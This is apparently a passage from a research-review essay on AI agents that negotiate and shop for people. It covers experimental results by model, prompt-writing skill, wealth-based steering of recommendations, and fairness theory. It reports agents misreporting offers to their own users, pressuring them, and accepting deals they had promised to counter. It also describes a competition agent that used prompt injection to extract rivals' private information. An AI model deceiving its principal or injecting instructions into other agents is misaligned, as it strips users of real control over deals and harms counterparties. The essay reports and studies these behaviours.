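A closer comparison uses two models from the same company. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had agents bargain over supply contracts. The buyer had private information about demand, and the two sides had to agree on a quantity and a payment. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini, it kept 65% of the surplus and made an average profit of $931. When they swapped roles, GPT-5-mini kept 48% and made $680. GPT-5.2 also held out longer as a seller, by 0.43 rounds on average.

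Bargaining position mattered even more than the model. Liang and Xu told both agents how much delay hurt each side. Across the pairings of these two models, buyers won about 67% of the surplus when delay hurt the seller most and about 26% when it hurt the buyer most. So a person who needs an apartment by Friday may do worse with an excellent agent than a patient person does with a mediocre one, at least if the landlord knows about the deadline.

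In two experiments, current models did not get better deals when they knew more about the other side. In *TERMS-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 13 models bargain with a simulated counterpart that followed fixed rules. All 13 won less of the surplus, by up to six percentage points, when the counterpart's messages gave genuine clues about how it would bargain than when they didn't. The researchers suggest that friendly messages led agents to concede too much. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that sellers' agents that knew the buyer's priorities conceded on them without asking for enough in return. Buyers did better as a result, and sellers did slightly worse.

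### Keeping to a limit and keeping it secret

An agent can lose the whole surplus by revealing its reservation price. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had pairs of identical models negotiate the price of a house. The seller would accept $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. People given the same task typically settled at the midpoint, $230,000. Pairs of GPT-4.1-mini agents and pairs of GPT-4o-mini agents typically settled at $225,000, which left the seller with none of the surplus. Sellers' agents often disclosed their limit early, although they had been told not to.

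In the experiment by Zhu, Sun and colleagues, many buyers' agents made the corresponding mistake of revealing their budget when sellers asked, and the sellers then raised their price towards that figure. Some agents with generous budgets paid more than the retail price. The DeepSeek models and the newer OpenAI models, such as o3 and GPT-4.1, avoided this.

Agents with larger budgets also bargained less hard. The average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller at the highest budget level than at the level with the largest discounts. Part of this gap arises because an agent with a small budget can only afford an item at a large discount. But the researchers also saw agents accept a price as soon as it was within budget, despite instructions to get the lowest price possible. Letting an agent treat a user's whole bank balance as its budget may therefore cost the user money.

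Some agents went beyond their limits. The smallest Qwen model in the main experiment exceeded the buyer's budget in 11.8% of cases and sold below cost in 7.9%. For DeepSeek-R1, the rates were 1.7% and 0.5%. These figures include tests with budgets so low that the right choice was to walk away, which agents had trouble doing.

Liang and Xu found an even sharper divide in their supply contracts. They sorted nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba into three tiers and told every agent to reject any contract that would lose money. One side still accepted a loss in 19.2% of negotiations between models in the weakest tier, compared with 0.6% in the middle tier and none among the companies' best models.

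Most of these failures came from two older models that don't reason step by step before answering. GPT-4o-mini made loss-making deals in 36.2% of its negotiations and Qwen2.5-14B in 20%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the third model in the weakest tier, can reason this way and made loss-making deals in only 2.9%. In about four fifths of the loss-making deals, a buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from the goods. This should be one of the easier disadvantages to remove, because ordinary software can calculate the expected profit and block a bad contract, as Liang and Xu recommend.

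An opponent can also get an agent to accept a price beyond its limit. Bergemann and colleagues included 200 listings for which no price would suit both sides. When o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold below its limit in 11.5% of these negotiations and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%. When o3 bargained with a copy of itself, neither side went beyond its limit. An agent that reliably keeps to its limit against an ordinary counterpart may therefore fail to do so against a stronger one.

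### Finding another buyer or seller

A good alternative strengthens an agent's position before it starts to haggle. If the bicycle's owner would accept $40 but already has an offer of $60, the next buyer has to pay at least $60. The ruby in *Project Deal* sold for $65 partly because it had several potential buyers.

*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) reports that leading models tend to fixate on the bids they already have instead of investigating other buyers. So an agent that negotiates patiently with each buyer could still settle for too little because it stopped looking for better offers.

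A tough agent can also lose a deal when the other side has alternatives. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) simulated a freight market in which shippers and carriers all negotiated with each other at the same time. A matching procedure then chose which agreed deals went ahead. Shippers preferred the cheapest carriers and carriers preferred the highest-paying shippers, so a carrier that had negotiated a high price could lose the job to a cheaper rival.

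One carrier's agent had learned to bargain only in isolated negotiations. It outperformed all eight rivals when carriers were scarce, but when shippers were scarce it found a partner in only 16% of cases, down from 62%. A second agent, trained against rivals, found a partner more than 91% of the time in every condition. But as a shipper, it earned less than all eight rivals in two of the three conditions, partly because of a technical mismatch between its training and the final market. Neither weakness would have shown up in a test of one buyer against one seller.

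### Transfers and real losses

Most of the price differences in these experiments are transfers between buyer and seller. For example, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini together realised 96.8% of the possible surplus, about the same as pairs of identical agents (96.1%), so the stronger model gained mainly by taking a larger share.

A better price for one side is a worse price for the other, so the gains from a stronger agent largely cancel out when both sides have one. Anthropic estimates that Opus raises the price by $2.68 when it sells and lowers it by $2.45 when it buys. Replacing Haiku with Opus on both sides would therefore raise the average price by only 23 cents.

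A missed deal reduces the combined gain of buyer and seller, but a deal made at a loss doesn't always. Suppose a seller's agent ignores its $40 limit and sells the bicycle for $35. If the buyer would have paid $70, the seller loses $5 and the buyer gains $35. Their combined gain is still $30, so the mistake has only moved money from the seller to the buyer. If the bicycle is worth just $30 to the buyer, each side loses $5 and the deal leaves them $10 worse off in total.

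Better agents do reduce real losses. In the supply-chain experiment, the best models realised 98.9% of the possible surplus, compared with 96.4% for the middle tier and 91.0% for the weakest. Across all tiers, agents lost about 4.6% of the surplus. Almost two thirds of that loss came from contracts for the wrong quantity, a quarter from failed negotiations, and only an eighth from loss-making deals. Much of what one side lost in the loss-making deals probably went to the other side.

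The best models also took more rounds to agree, 3.25 on average compared with 2.75 for the weakest. When Liang and Xu treated every round as a delay that reduced the deal's value, the two groups realised the same share of the surplus, about 65%. That calculation probably penalises delay too heavily for personal agents, because a round between them takes seconds unless they have to wait for their principals to approve something.

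### Whether the advantage levels off

Leading models now close nearly every deal worth making, but they still differ in how much of the surplus they win. Zhang and colleagues tested 13 models in 1,800 negotiations each, all with the same simulated counterpart. The table shows eight of them and, for comparison, a simple rule that concedes 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer. A failed negotiation counts as winning none of the surplus.

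| | Worthwhile deals closed | Share of surplus won |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.2% | 66% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.8% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 64% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 53% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 99.9% | 52% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 19% |
| Fixed 30% rule | 99.9% | 39% |

In the bicycle example, where the surplus is $30, the difference between Claude Opus 4.6 and Doubao would be worth about $5. Even the best models earned only about 77% of what an ideal strategy would have against this counterpart. When the researchers repeated the test with prices based on real Amazon products, the gaps between stronger and weaker models tended to widen.

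General capability doesn't fully explain the remaining differences. Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly worse than its predecessor, and Gemma 4, a 31-billion-parameter model that anyone can download, matched Gemini 3.1 Pro. A person who pays for the newest model may therefore not get the best negotiator.

Bargaining style seems to explain part of this. Liang and Xu also had the three companies' best models bargain with each other. Every negotiation ended in a deal, but Gemini 3 Pro won 67% of the surplus as a buyer, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27% as a seller. Gemini opened aggressively, and Qwen tended to respond passively, with prices based on its costs. Which agent does better can thus depend on the opponent and on whether the agent is buying or selling.

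Shah and colleagues conclude that better models don't negotiate better at all, but they tested only four small OpenAI models, each against a copy of itself. That design can show that two agents settle at an odd price, but not which of two different agents would get the better deal. The other experiments are better evidence because they matched weaker models directly against stronger ones, and the stronger model mostly did better.

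Software built specifically for negotiation could also give one side an advantage. In the freight market, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues compared nine language models with the two strongest of their purpose-built programs. The language models did significantly worse in 32 of 36 comparisons and significantly better in none. These were downloadable models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, much less capable than the ones behind Muse and Dots. One of them, a version of DeepSeek-R1, almost never found a partner because it ran too slowly on the researchers' computer to answer within 90 seconds. Still, a company that negotiates thousands of similar contracts has more reason to build such a program than someone selling a bicycle, so businesses could keep an advantage even if everyone had access to the same language models.

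## Why the same agent serves some people worse

Two people can get different results from the same agent. One may give it better instructions. The agent may also treat them differently because of what it has learned about them, for example by reading their email.

### Bargaining over the same car

*Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2025) tested the effect of instructions with a game about a used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, leaving a surplus of $4,000 to divide. If the agents failed to agree, neither side gained anything. Each participant wrote instructions for a selling agent and a buying agent, and could test them in simulated negotiations as often as they liked. The agents then bargained with other participants' agents. Everyone had the same goal, because the bonus was $1 for every $1,000 of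 surplus, averaged over the two roles.

In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), 299 people wrote instructions for agents that all ran on the same model, according to *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, a summary by eLLMo, a company that sells simulated customers. About 73% of the variation in how the agents divided the surplus depended on who had written their instructions, according to Bronevetsky's notes on the paper, taken from a talk by Imas. If the instructions made no difference, the results would vary only because of the model's randomness.

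| Information used to predict the result | Share of the variation it explains |
|---|---|
| Which people wrote the instructions | 73% |
| The text of the instructions | 63% |
| The writers' measured characteristics | 17% |

These figures overlap, so they can't be added together. The agents knew nothing about their principals beyond the instructions, so a person's characteristics could matter only through what they wrote. To analyse the text, Imas and colleagues converted it into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent its meaning. The embeddings captured most of what was predictable about each writer, but they don't show which sentences affected earnings.

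The measured characteristics included demographics, personality, risk attitudes, negotiating experience and behaviour in simple economic games. Explaining 17% of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.41 between predicted and actual results. That is enough to create differences between groups, but the characteristics are a poor guide to how any one person will do. Bronevetsky lists demographics, behaviour in the games and negotiating experience as the strongest predictors. Imas and colleagues also found that users' personality traits affected how their agents behaved.

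When people bargained with each other, women did worse than men as sellers, but women's selling agents did better than men's. The agents had no information about gender, so the women must have written different instructions. One guess is that their instructions were warmer and that this helped their agents lose fewer deals. PsyPost's *People prefer negotiating with women over men, study suggests* describes experiments in which people who read negotiation transcripts rated the women as warmer and more competent, even when the researchers had labelled them as men.

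### Machine fluency

Imas and colleagues use the term machine fluency for a person's skill at instructing an agent to pursue what the person wants. No instructions can cover every situation, so the agent fills the gaps in its own way. A seller who asks only for the best possible deal may get an agent that avoids conflict or closes quickly, because both are plausible readings of the request. Imas and colleagues call this risk specification hazard. They also gave participants examples of bad instructions, which set rigid price limits, and good ones, which explained the overall goal and described a strategy.

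It isn't clear how much of the 73% reflects skill. Winning the entire surplus in both roles would have earned a bonus of only $4, compared with $2 for an even split, so some people may have made less effort. Others may have used a phrase that happened to suit this model. A general skill should carry over from one task to another, but eLLMo reports that participants instructed their buying agents more effectively than their selling agents.

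Agents also produced somewhat more unequal results than people did. In a comparison group of 304 people who bargained directly, about 35% of deals split the surplus evenly, compared with about 14% of the agents' deals, where some sellers got almost nothing. The overall difference was modest, since variance was 16.5% higher with agents and results therefore typically lay about 8% further from the average. The comparison doesn't show whether personal differences matter more when people use agents, because each person in the human version bargained with only one partner, and the person's effect on the result can't be separated from the partner's.

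Changing to a better model made little difference, probably because the gains largely cancel out when both sides have a stronger agent. The differences between people's instructions remain. Bronevetsky's notes suggest that training agents to negotiate could reduce the effect of these differences by making agents depend less on how people describe a strategy. But the effect could be larger outside the experiment, where people don't all want the same thing.

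### Warm and assertive instructions

A competition at MIT in February 2025 gives a better idea of which instructions work. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes how 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. In the final round, every agent negotiated twice with every other agent over a rental contract, a job contract and the price of a chair. The agents held 180,098 negotiations over the whole competition.

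The researchers had GPT-4.5 score each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (being friendly and showing an understanding of the other side's needs) and for dominance (being firm and pressing one's own interests). A set of instructions could score high on both.

| | Warmer instructions | More dominant instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching a deal | Higher | Lower |
| Agent's gain from the chair, counting failures as zero | Higher | Higher |
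| Agent's gain from the two contracts, counting failures as zero | Higher | No clear difference |
| Agent's gain from the contracts when it reached a deal | Lower | Higher |

Warm agents did well mainly because they lost fewer deals. Suppose one agent closes 90% of its negotiations and wins 45% of the surplus in those deals, while another closes 70% and wins 55%. Across all negotiations, the first averages 40.5% of the surplus and the second 38.5%, even though the second gets a better price when it closes.

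Some participants did much more than tell their agents to be firm. One told an agent that only winning mattered, and other agents routinely walked away from negotiations with it, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t*. Another participant's agent, Therapist 2.0, built rapport, then used what it had learned to claim more for itself, and it did well on several measures. The overall winner, NegoMate, reasoned step by step about its goals and possible concessions before making an offer.

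Technical knowledge helped too. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh describes an agent that was among the best at claiming value. It tried to make its opponents reveal private information through prompt injection, which means slipping text into a conversation so that another model treats it as an instruction. A person who knows such tricks could have an advantage over someone with the same model who is merely a good negotiator.

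The competition can't show that warmth caused the better results, because participants chose their own styles, and those who wrote warmly may also have written more carefully. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, adds that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and will keep negotiating however the other side behaves. A tenant with nowhere else to live is in that position.

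### Why aggressive instructions made no clear difference in Project Deal

Telling an agent to be aggressive had no clear effect on prices in Anthropic's Project Deal. In the MIT competition, dominant agents did better in the deals they completed. Failed negotiations can't explain the lack of a clear effect in Project Deal, because its prices also came only from completed deals.

One likely reason is that the participants didn't write their own instructions. Anthropic based the agents' prompts on interviews that Claude held with them. An interview makes sure everyone covers the important points, so the interviews probably removed many of the differences that mattered in the Camry game. The test also involved a single request about style, while Imas and colleagues compared entire strategies.

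Anthropic's analysis adjusted for the higher asking prices of aggressive sellers, which may also have hidden part of the effect. A high opening price is one of the main ways a tough seller gets more, so the adjustment could remove what made aggression work. But these sellers may have asked for more because they had better things to sell.

If the interview did even out the results, companies could make machine fluency matter less by having agents ask good questions. Someone who types one vague sentence would then be at less of a disadvantage to someone who knows how to write a strategy.

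### What agents infer about a user's wealth

An instruction can also give an agent information that works against its principal, as large budgets did in the experiment by Zhu, Sun and colleagues. But an agent that can read its principal's email can form an impression of what they can afford without being told a budget. Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, ran about 325,000 trials to find out how this affects recommendations. They gave 13 models the same lists of 200 flights from Denver to Chicago, 200 health insurance plans and 200 doctoral programmes in computer science. The models recommended five options at a time to 32 invented users, all called Alex. Finances, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood each had two possible versions, and the 32 users covered every combination.

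Users revealed nothing about money in their requests. A user might say only that they had a meeting in Chicago. Priyanshu and colleagues subtracted the average price recommended to users in financial trouble from the average recommended to wealthy users. The table shows this difference for eight of the models when they could look up the user's full profile.

| | Flights | Insurance, per month | Doctoral programmes, per year |
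|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $3,467 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $176 | $151 | $2,406 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | $138 | $195 | $2,872 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $1,061 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 | $763 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | $14 | $17 | −$2,056 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 | $1,622 |

The missing figure is for a test in which Gemini too often recommended programmes that weren't on the list. Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every category with usable results. For Claude Opus 4.8, the insurance gap would be about $3,400 a year.

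Most of the gap came from higher prices for the wealthy. Flights recommended to wealthy users cost $85 more on average than those recommended without any personal information, while flights recommended to poorer users cost $51 less. For insurance, wealthy users' recommendations cost $172 more and poorer users' cost $14 less, though the $14 difference could be due to chance.

More capable models didn't reliably produce smaller gaps. The flight gap grew from $13 for GPT-5-nano to $74 for GPT-5-mini and $107 for GPT-5, then fell slightly to $92 for GPT-5.5. The two smallest gaps had different causes. Qwen3.5-2B looked up the financial information in only 30% of trials, while GPT-5-nano found it but made little use of it. An agent can therefore have access to such information without steering its user towards higher prices.

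### Requests for the cheapest option

Some agents kept recommending more expensive flights to wealthy users who had asked for the cheapest. In response to that request, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights that averaged $336 for wealthy users and $128 for poorer ones. Each figure is an average of five flights, so even an agent that followed the request would have exceeded the lowest fare of $91, but it would have recommended the same flights to both groups. Agents seldom mentioned that they had weighed price against anything else, and they usually didn't say that a cheaper flight was available.

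The same request worked much better with other models. The gap was $21 for GPT-5, compared with $107 across all flight trials, and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8, compared with $198. So Opus, which had the largest gap overall, mostly did what users asked once they mentioned price.

A maximum price in dollars brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, though again not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gap shrank partly because Priyanshu and colleagues set the limit so that only the cheapest quarter of the options qualified, which left little room for a difference. Still, knowing to say "under $150" instead of "cheap" is a form of machine fluency, since a dollar limit leaves the agent less to interpret. An agent may judge cheapness by what it thinks the user can afford.

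### Blocking personal data

Priyanshu and colleagues also tested whether users could avoid this treatment by withholding information. Blocking the financial part of the profile reduced the flight gaps from between $92 and $198 to between −$1 and $17.

Blocking other information narrowed the gap much less and sometimes widened it. When GPT-5.5 wasn't given a user's occupation, its insurance gap rose by 40%, from $122 to $171 a month. The gap rose by 13% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12% for Claude Opus 4.8. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that the agents put more weight on the financial details they still had. The researchers tested many combinations, so the largest increase may be partly due to chance.

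Real users can't always separate their financial data from everything else. When agents had only an inbox, the flight gap was about a third as large as with the full profile. Subject lines alone had no clear effect, so the agents evidently drew their conclusions from the messages themselves. For some models, the gap was larger when they could open only two emails than when they could read the whole inbox. It was $248 compared with $59 for Claude Opus 4.8, and $175 compared with $91 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini nearly always opened the two messages about money first, and reading more emails may have diluted their influence.

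### Whether agents are guessing what people want

If someone says only that they have a meeting in Chicago, the agent has to guess how they like to travel. Wealthy people tend to buy more comfortable seats, and a human assistant would take that into account. An agent that offered everyone the $91 flight would serve some travellers badly. Priyanshu and colleagues acknowledge that they measured prices, not whether users would have been happier with other recommendations, and that the more expensive flights often had better seats or fewer stops.

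This defence is reasonable for flights when the user hasn't mentioned price, but it fails when the user has asked for the cheapest option, because the agent then doesn't have to guess the user's preference.

It is also weaker for insurance. The agents tended to recommend plans with lower deductibles (the amount patients pay before the insurance starts to pay) to wealthier users. A person with large savings can absorb an unexpected bill more easily, so in standard economic theory the extra cover is worth less to them, other things being equal. Poorer people may be unable to afford the higher premium, but that doesn't give wealthy people a reason to pay it.

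When agents recommend doctoral programmes, their guesses may hurt poorer users more. They tended to recommend higher-ranked universities to wealthier applicants and fully funded places to poorer ones. Full funding matters a great deal to someone without savings, but an applicant who would gladly have borrowed to attend a higher-ranked university may never learn that this was an option.

In all these cases, the agent could ask what the user wants, or show a cheap and an expensive option with the reason for each. Past purchases would also be better evidence of what the user wants than wealth, since many wealthy people fly economy. Priyanshu and colleagues tested invented users who were either wealthy or in trouble, using a single request with neutral background instructions. So the gaps may be smaller for people with ordinary incomes, or for products whose developers have tried to prevent them.

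Traits other than wealth can affect an agent's advice. ZME Science reported on a test in which ChatGPT advised women to ask for lower pay than men with identical qualifications. ChatGPT and Claude also gave different advice depending on the user's ethnicity and migration status. The models are from 2025 or earlier, but the results complicate the finding about women's agents in the Camry game, because those agents didn't know who had instructed them and a personal agent usually will.

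### When the user takes part in the negotiation

People also differ in how much time they have to help their agent. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) had eight models play seven negotiation games with and without a user present, with an AI model playing the user. Without a user, the agent started with a full description of what its principal wanted. With a user present, the agent had to ask what they wanted, could consult them during the negotiation, and needed their consent to any deal. The other side's agent always worked alone.

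| How the user took part | Change in the user's payout | Agents that misled or pressured their own user |
|---|---|---|
| Answered questions throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% |
| Helped only at the start | +7.0% | 8.8% |
| Said only things like "I'll leave it to you" | −0.3% | 8.6% |

The extra money seems to come from what the user contributes. Agents with an active user held out longer, making 5.0 offers on average, compared with 2.9 for agents without one. They also presented a flexible wish as a fixed limit more often, in 17% of negotiations compared with 3%. For example, one user described a target as strong but flexible, and the agent told the other side that it was non-negotiable. Presenting wishes as limits was only weakly related to better results.

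Users gained most when the two sides were dividing a single sum of money. Payouts rose 36% in a game about the price of one item and 26% in a game about splitting $100, but they didn't change significantly in two games where both sides could gain by trading several kinds of goods. Much of the benefit was therefore a transfer from the other side, and it would probably shrink if that side's user also took part.

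The simulated user may have been a better adviser than most people would be. It ran on GPT-5.6 Terra, which is more capable than the models behind some of the agents it advised. This difference in capability can't explain the whole gain, because agents that also ran on Terra still gained 9.6%. But a real user may not know exactly what they want or may not answer promptly. Someone who can't take calls at work would get less of this benefit from the same agent than someone who can reply at any time.

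The agents' dishonesty towards their own users is harder to explain. The most common problem was misreporting, such as telling the user that the other side had offered $52 when the offer was $48. In one case the agent promised to make a counteroffer, accepted the other side's proposal instead, and blamed "the system". Some increase was inevitable, because an agent can mislead its user only if it has one to talk to. But this behaviour had almost no correlation with the payout, which suggests that it was a fault rather than a tactic.

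Claude Haiku 4.5 misled or pressured its user in 50% of negotiations, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 1.6%. Another AI model identified these cases from the transcripts, so the exact rates depend on its judgement. Such behaviour matters for products that rely on the user's approval. Users in this experiment also had to approve each deal but couldn't see the agents' conversation, and a person who approves a deal based on a false report has little real control over it.

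### Agents whose provider earns from sellers

Nobody in these experiments paid the agent's provider to favour a seller, but a commercial provider could have that conflict of interest. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "shadow principals" for the developers, platforms and advertisers whose goals an agent may serve alongside its user's.

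Suppose an agent finds two televisions. The first costs $500 and is worth $600 to the principal, a gain of $100. The second costs $560 and is worth $610, a gain of $50, but its seller pays the agent's provider a 5% commission. Recommending the second television earns the provider $28 and leaves the principal $50 worse off. The principal may never notice, because the second television is still worth buying and the request for approval doesn't show the first.

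Stocker and Lehr's case is theoretical, and they don't measure how often this happens. The results of Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that it would be hard to detect from recommendations alone. Their agents steered wealthy users towards higher prices without any commission, so an expensive recommendation doesn't prove that a seller paid for it. But a commission would give the provider less reason to correct this steering. With a 5% commission, the provider would earn an extra $9.90 on a flight that costs $198 more.

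How people pay for agents could be another source of inequality. Meta earns most of its money from advertising and offers Muse free for most uses. This is a possible conflict of interest, though not evidence that Muse favours advertisers. Subscription agents can have conflicts too, since a provider can charge both the user and the seller. But if payments from sellers fund the free agents, people who can't afford a subscription will be more exposed to biased recommendations, even if their agents run on the same model. Giving the agent better instructions would help them only if they knew what it had left out, which is one argument for a legal duty of loyalty.

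## When people see unequal agents as unfair, and how they respond

A person whose agent accepts a poor price may never find out. Participants in Project Deal, for example, rated the weaker model's deals just as fair as the stronger model's. Their ratings don't show that the difference between the models was fair, because an inequality can be unjust without anyone noticing it. People can also resent a difference that has a good justification. Whether people object to unequal agents depends on what they can see and how they judge it, which is separate from the moral question of whether the inequality is unjust.

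### Agents as a matter of justice

Sharp and colleagues draw on the philosopher John Rawls, who was concerned with how a society distributes "all-purpose means", the things that help people whatever they want from life. Income is one example, since it helps both someone who wants to start a business and someone who wants more time for their church. An agent could be useful in the same way, and Sharp and colleagues suggest that, on Rawls's view, the distribution of agents would then be a matter of justice.

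Rawls didn't demand that everyone have the same amount. His difference principle allows inequalities of income and wealth if they make the worst-off group as well off as possible. Suppose help with bargaining brings two people the following gains each year:

| Arrangement | Poorer person | Wealthier person |
|---|---|---|
| The wealthier person has a human broker and nobody has an agent | $0 | $100 |
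| Everyone has a free basic agent, and a better one is for sale | $40 | $130 |
| Everyone has the same agent | $55 | $55 |

In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue that agents could give ordinary people the kind of help that lawyers and brokers now give mainly to the wealthy. They accept that people with weaker agents may lose out, but consider it an open question whether this is more troubling than existing inequalities. In the example, introducing free basic agents helps both people and narrows the gap from $100 to $90.

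Equal agents would give the poorer person another $15, so a follower of Rawls would still ask whether they are feasible. If companies stopped improving agents that they couldn't sell at a premium, equal agents might bring each person only $30, and the difference principle would favour the unequal ones. To support their reply, Pattison and colleagues therefore need to compare unequal agents with the help people have today, while a follower of Rawls needs to compare them with every arrangement a society could realistically choose. Neither paper measures these differences.

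Both comparisons also have to include what people lose to each other's agents. If a free agent saves a tenant $300 a year on bills but the landlord's better agent raises the rent by $400 a year, the tenant is $100 a year worse off.

Some losses also matter more than others. Sharp and colleagues worry that wealthy people's agents could get them better results from health care and the courts, and that public services might adapt to agents so much that people without one struggle to use them. Rawls put fair access to jobs and positions ahead of raising incomes, so by his standard, cheaper purchases wouldn't make up for agents that shut poorer applicants out of good jobs.

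### Why people turn down profitable deals

Economists often study reactions to unequal shares with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Many people reject low offers, although accepting would earn them more. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, explained this by assuming that people dislike unequal results, especially when they get less than others. For two people, the value of a deal is

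own gain − *α* × (amount by which the other person gets more) − *β* × (amount by which the other person gets less)

Only one of the two differences can apply at a time, and the other counts as zero. Fehr and Schmidt assume that *α* is at least as large as *β*, so people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead.

Suppose someone with an *α* of 1 is offered 30 out of 100. The other person would get 70, which is 40 more, so the deal is worth 30 − 40 = −10. Rejecting it leaves both with nothing and is worth 0, so this person rejects it. In general, the lowest acceptable offer out of 100 is 100*α* ÷ (1 + 2*α*). Fehr and Schmidt used the following mix of people to illustrate the model:

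| Weight on being behind (*α*) | Share of people | Lowest acceptable offer out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | Any positive amount |
| 0.5 | 30% | 25 |
| 1 | 30% | 33.3 |
| 4 | 10% | 44.4 |

A proposer who cares only about money does best by offering 34. About 90% of people accept that offer, and the proposer earns 59.4 on average. An offer of 1 would earn only 29.7, because 70% of people would reject it. The risk of rejection therefore leads the proposer to offer more, even to people who would have accepted much less.

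This protection depends on seeing the other side's gain. If the bicycle from the earlier example, with limits of $40 and $70, sells for $65, the buyer gains $5 and the seller $25. A buyer with an *α* of 1 who knows this values the deal at 5 − 20 = −15 and refuses, so the $30 surplus is lost. The highest price this buyer would accept is $60. A buyer who doesn't know the seller's limit sees only a price $5 below their own limit and accepts.

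Even a buyer who sees the gap may not refuse the deal if the seller has other customers. If someone else will pay $65, refusing leaves the first buyer with nothing while the seller still gains $25. The first buyer values that outcome at −25, compared with −15 for buying. The same calculation applies if the buyer is comparing themselves with a neighbour whose better agent found a similar bicycle for $45, because refusing to buy doesn't change the neighbour's $25 gain. In this model, resentment is most likely to prevent trades between two sides who depend on each other.

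Agents could also remove the protection. An agent told only to maximise its principal's money would accept 1 out of 100, even if it could see the other side's share. A proposer who knew this would have no reason to offer 34. The principal could instead tell the agent to refuse anything below a third, but that would help only if the other side knew about the instruction and believed it.

### Which price differences people accept

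Fehr and Schmidt's formula depends only on how much each person gets, but people also care about why the amounts differ. In *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (1986), Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked residents of Toronto and Vancouver to judge invented business decisions.

| Decision | Judgement |
|---|---|
| A hardware store raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a snowstorm | 82% unfair |
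| A grocer pays 30 cents more for each lettuce and raises the price by 30 cents | 79% acceptable |
| A landlord raises the rent by an extra $40 a month after learning that the tenant has taken a job nearby and is unlikely to move | 91% unfair |
| During a shortage, a dealer who sold a car at list price charges $200 above it | 71% unfair |
| During a shortage, a dealer who sold a car at $200 below list price ends the discount | 58% acceptable |

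Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler concluded that people judge a price against a reference, usually what the firm charged before. People think it fair for a firm to raise its price to protect its usual profit, but unfair to raise it only because customers have become easier to exploit.

The landlord's decision most closely resembles what a well-informed agent might do. In Liang and Xu's experiment, buyers' agents won a much smaller share when delay hurt the buyer most and both sides knew it. A tenant would probably object to learning that a landlord's agent had raised the rent after working out that the tenant couldn't move, even if a human landlord could have done the same.

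The two car dealers both raised their prices by $200, but people were much more tolerant of the one who did it by ending a discount. Someone with a weak agent may likewise feel less wronged by paying list price while people with better agents get discounts than by paying a surcharge. Presenting the price gap as a discount could make it easier to accept without reducing it. It's less clear how people would judge prices that agents negotiate individually, because there may be no usual price to compare them with.

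### Paying to punish people who used AI

People can also object to how someone earned their money. Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, tested whether people would pay to reduce the earnings of others who had used AI. Workers counted emojis in five pictures for a bonus of 20 pence per correct answer, and some could click a button to see the correct count from an AI model. Another 491 people, chosen to represent the British population, then each received 40 pence, which they could keep or spend to destroy part of a worker's bonus. Each penny spent destroyed five pence. These participants saw only workers who had earned the full £1.

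| Pictures for which the worker used AI | Share of bonus destroyed, use recorded | Share destroyed, use reported by the worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 32.3% |

Participants destroyed more of workers' earnings when the workers had used more AI. Niszczota and Grützner attribute this mainly to a belief that people should earn rewards through effort. Participants rated heavy users of AI as lazier and less competent. Having less money than the workers can't explain the result, because every worker had earned the same amount and participants were paid more than workers, at up to £2.65 including a fixed fee, compared with £2.

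Punishing a worker by destroying 36% of their bonus cost only about seven pence. Punishment also varied widely around the average, and at least half of participants destroyed no more than 20% of the bonus even when the worker had used AI for every picture.

Having access to AI didn't itself provoke punishment. Workers who had access but didn't use it lost 9.7% of their bonus, about the same as workers who had no access (9.8%). Workers who merely said they hadn't used it lost slightly more, which suggests that some people didn't believe them.

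These reactions may matter more for job applications, where people expect effort, than for finding a cheap flight. They may also weaken as agents become common. Participants who often used language models increased their punishment less than others did as a worker's AI use rose, although this may reflect who chooses to use the models.

### Bargaining with people labelled as AI

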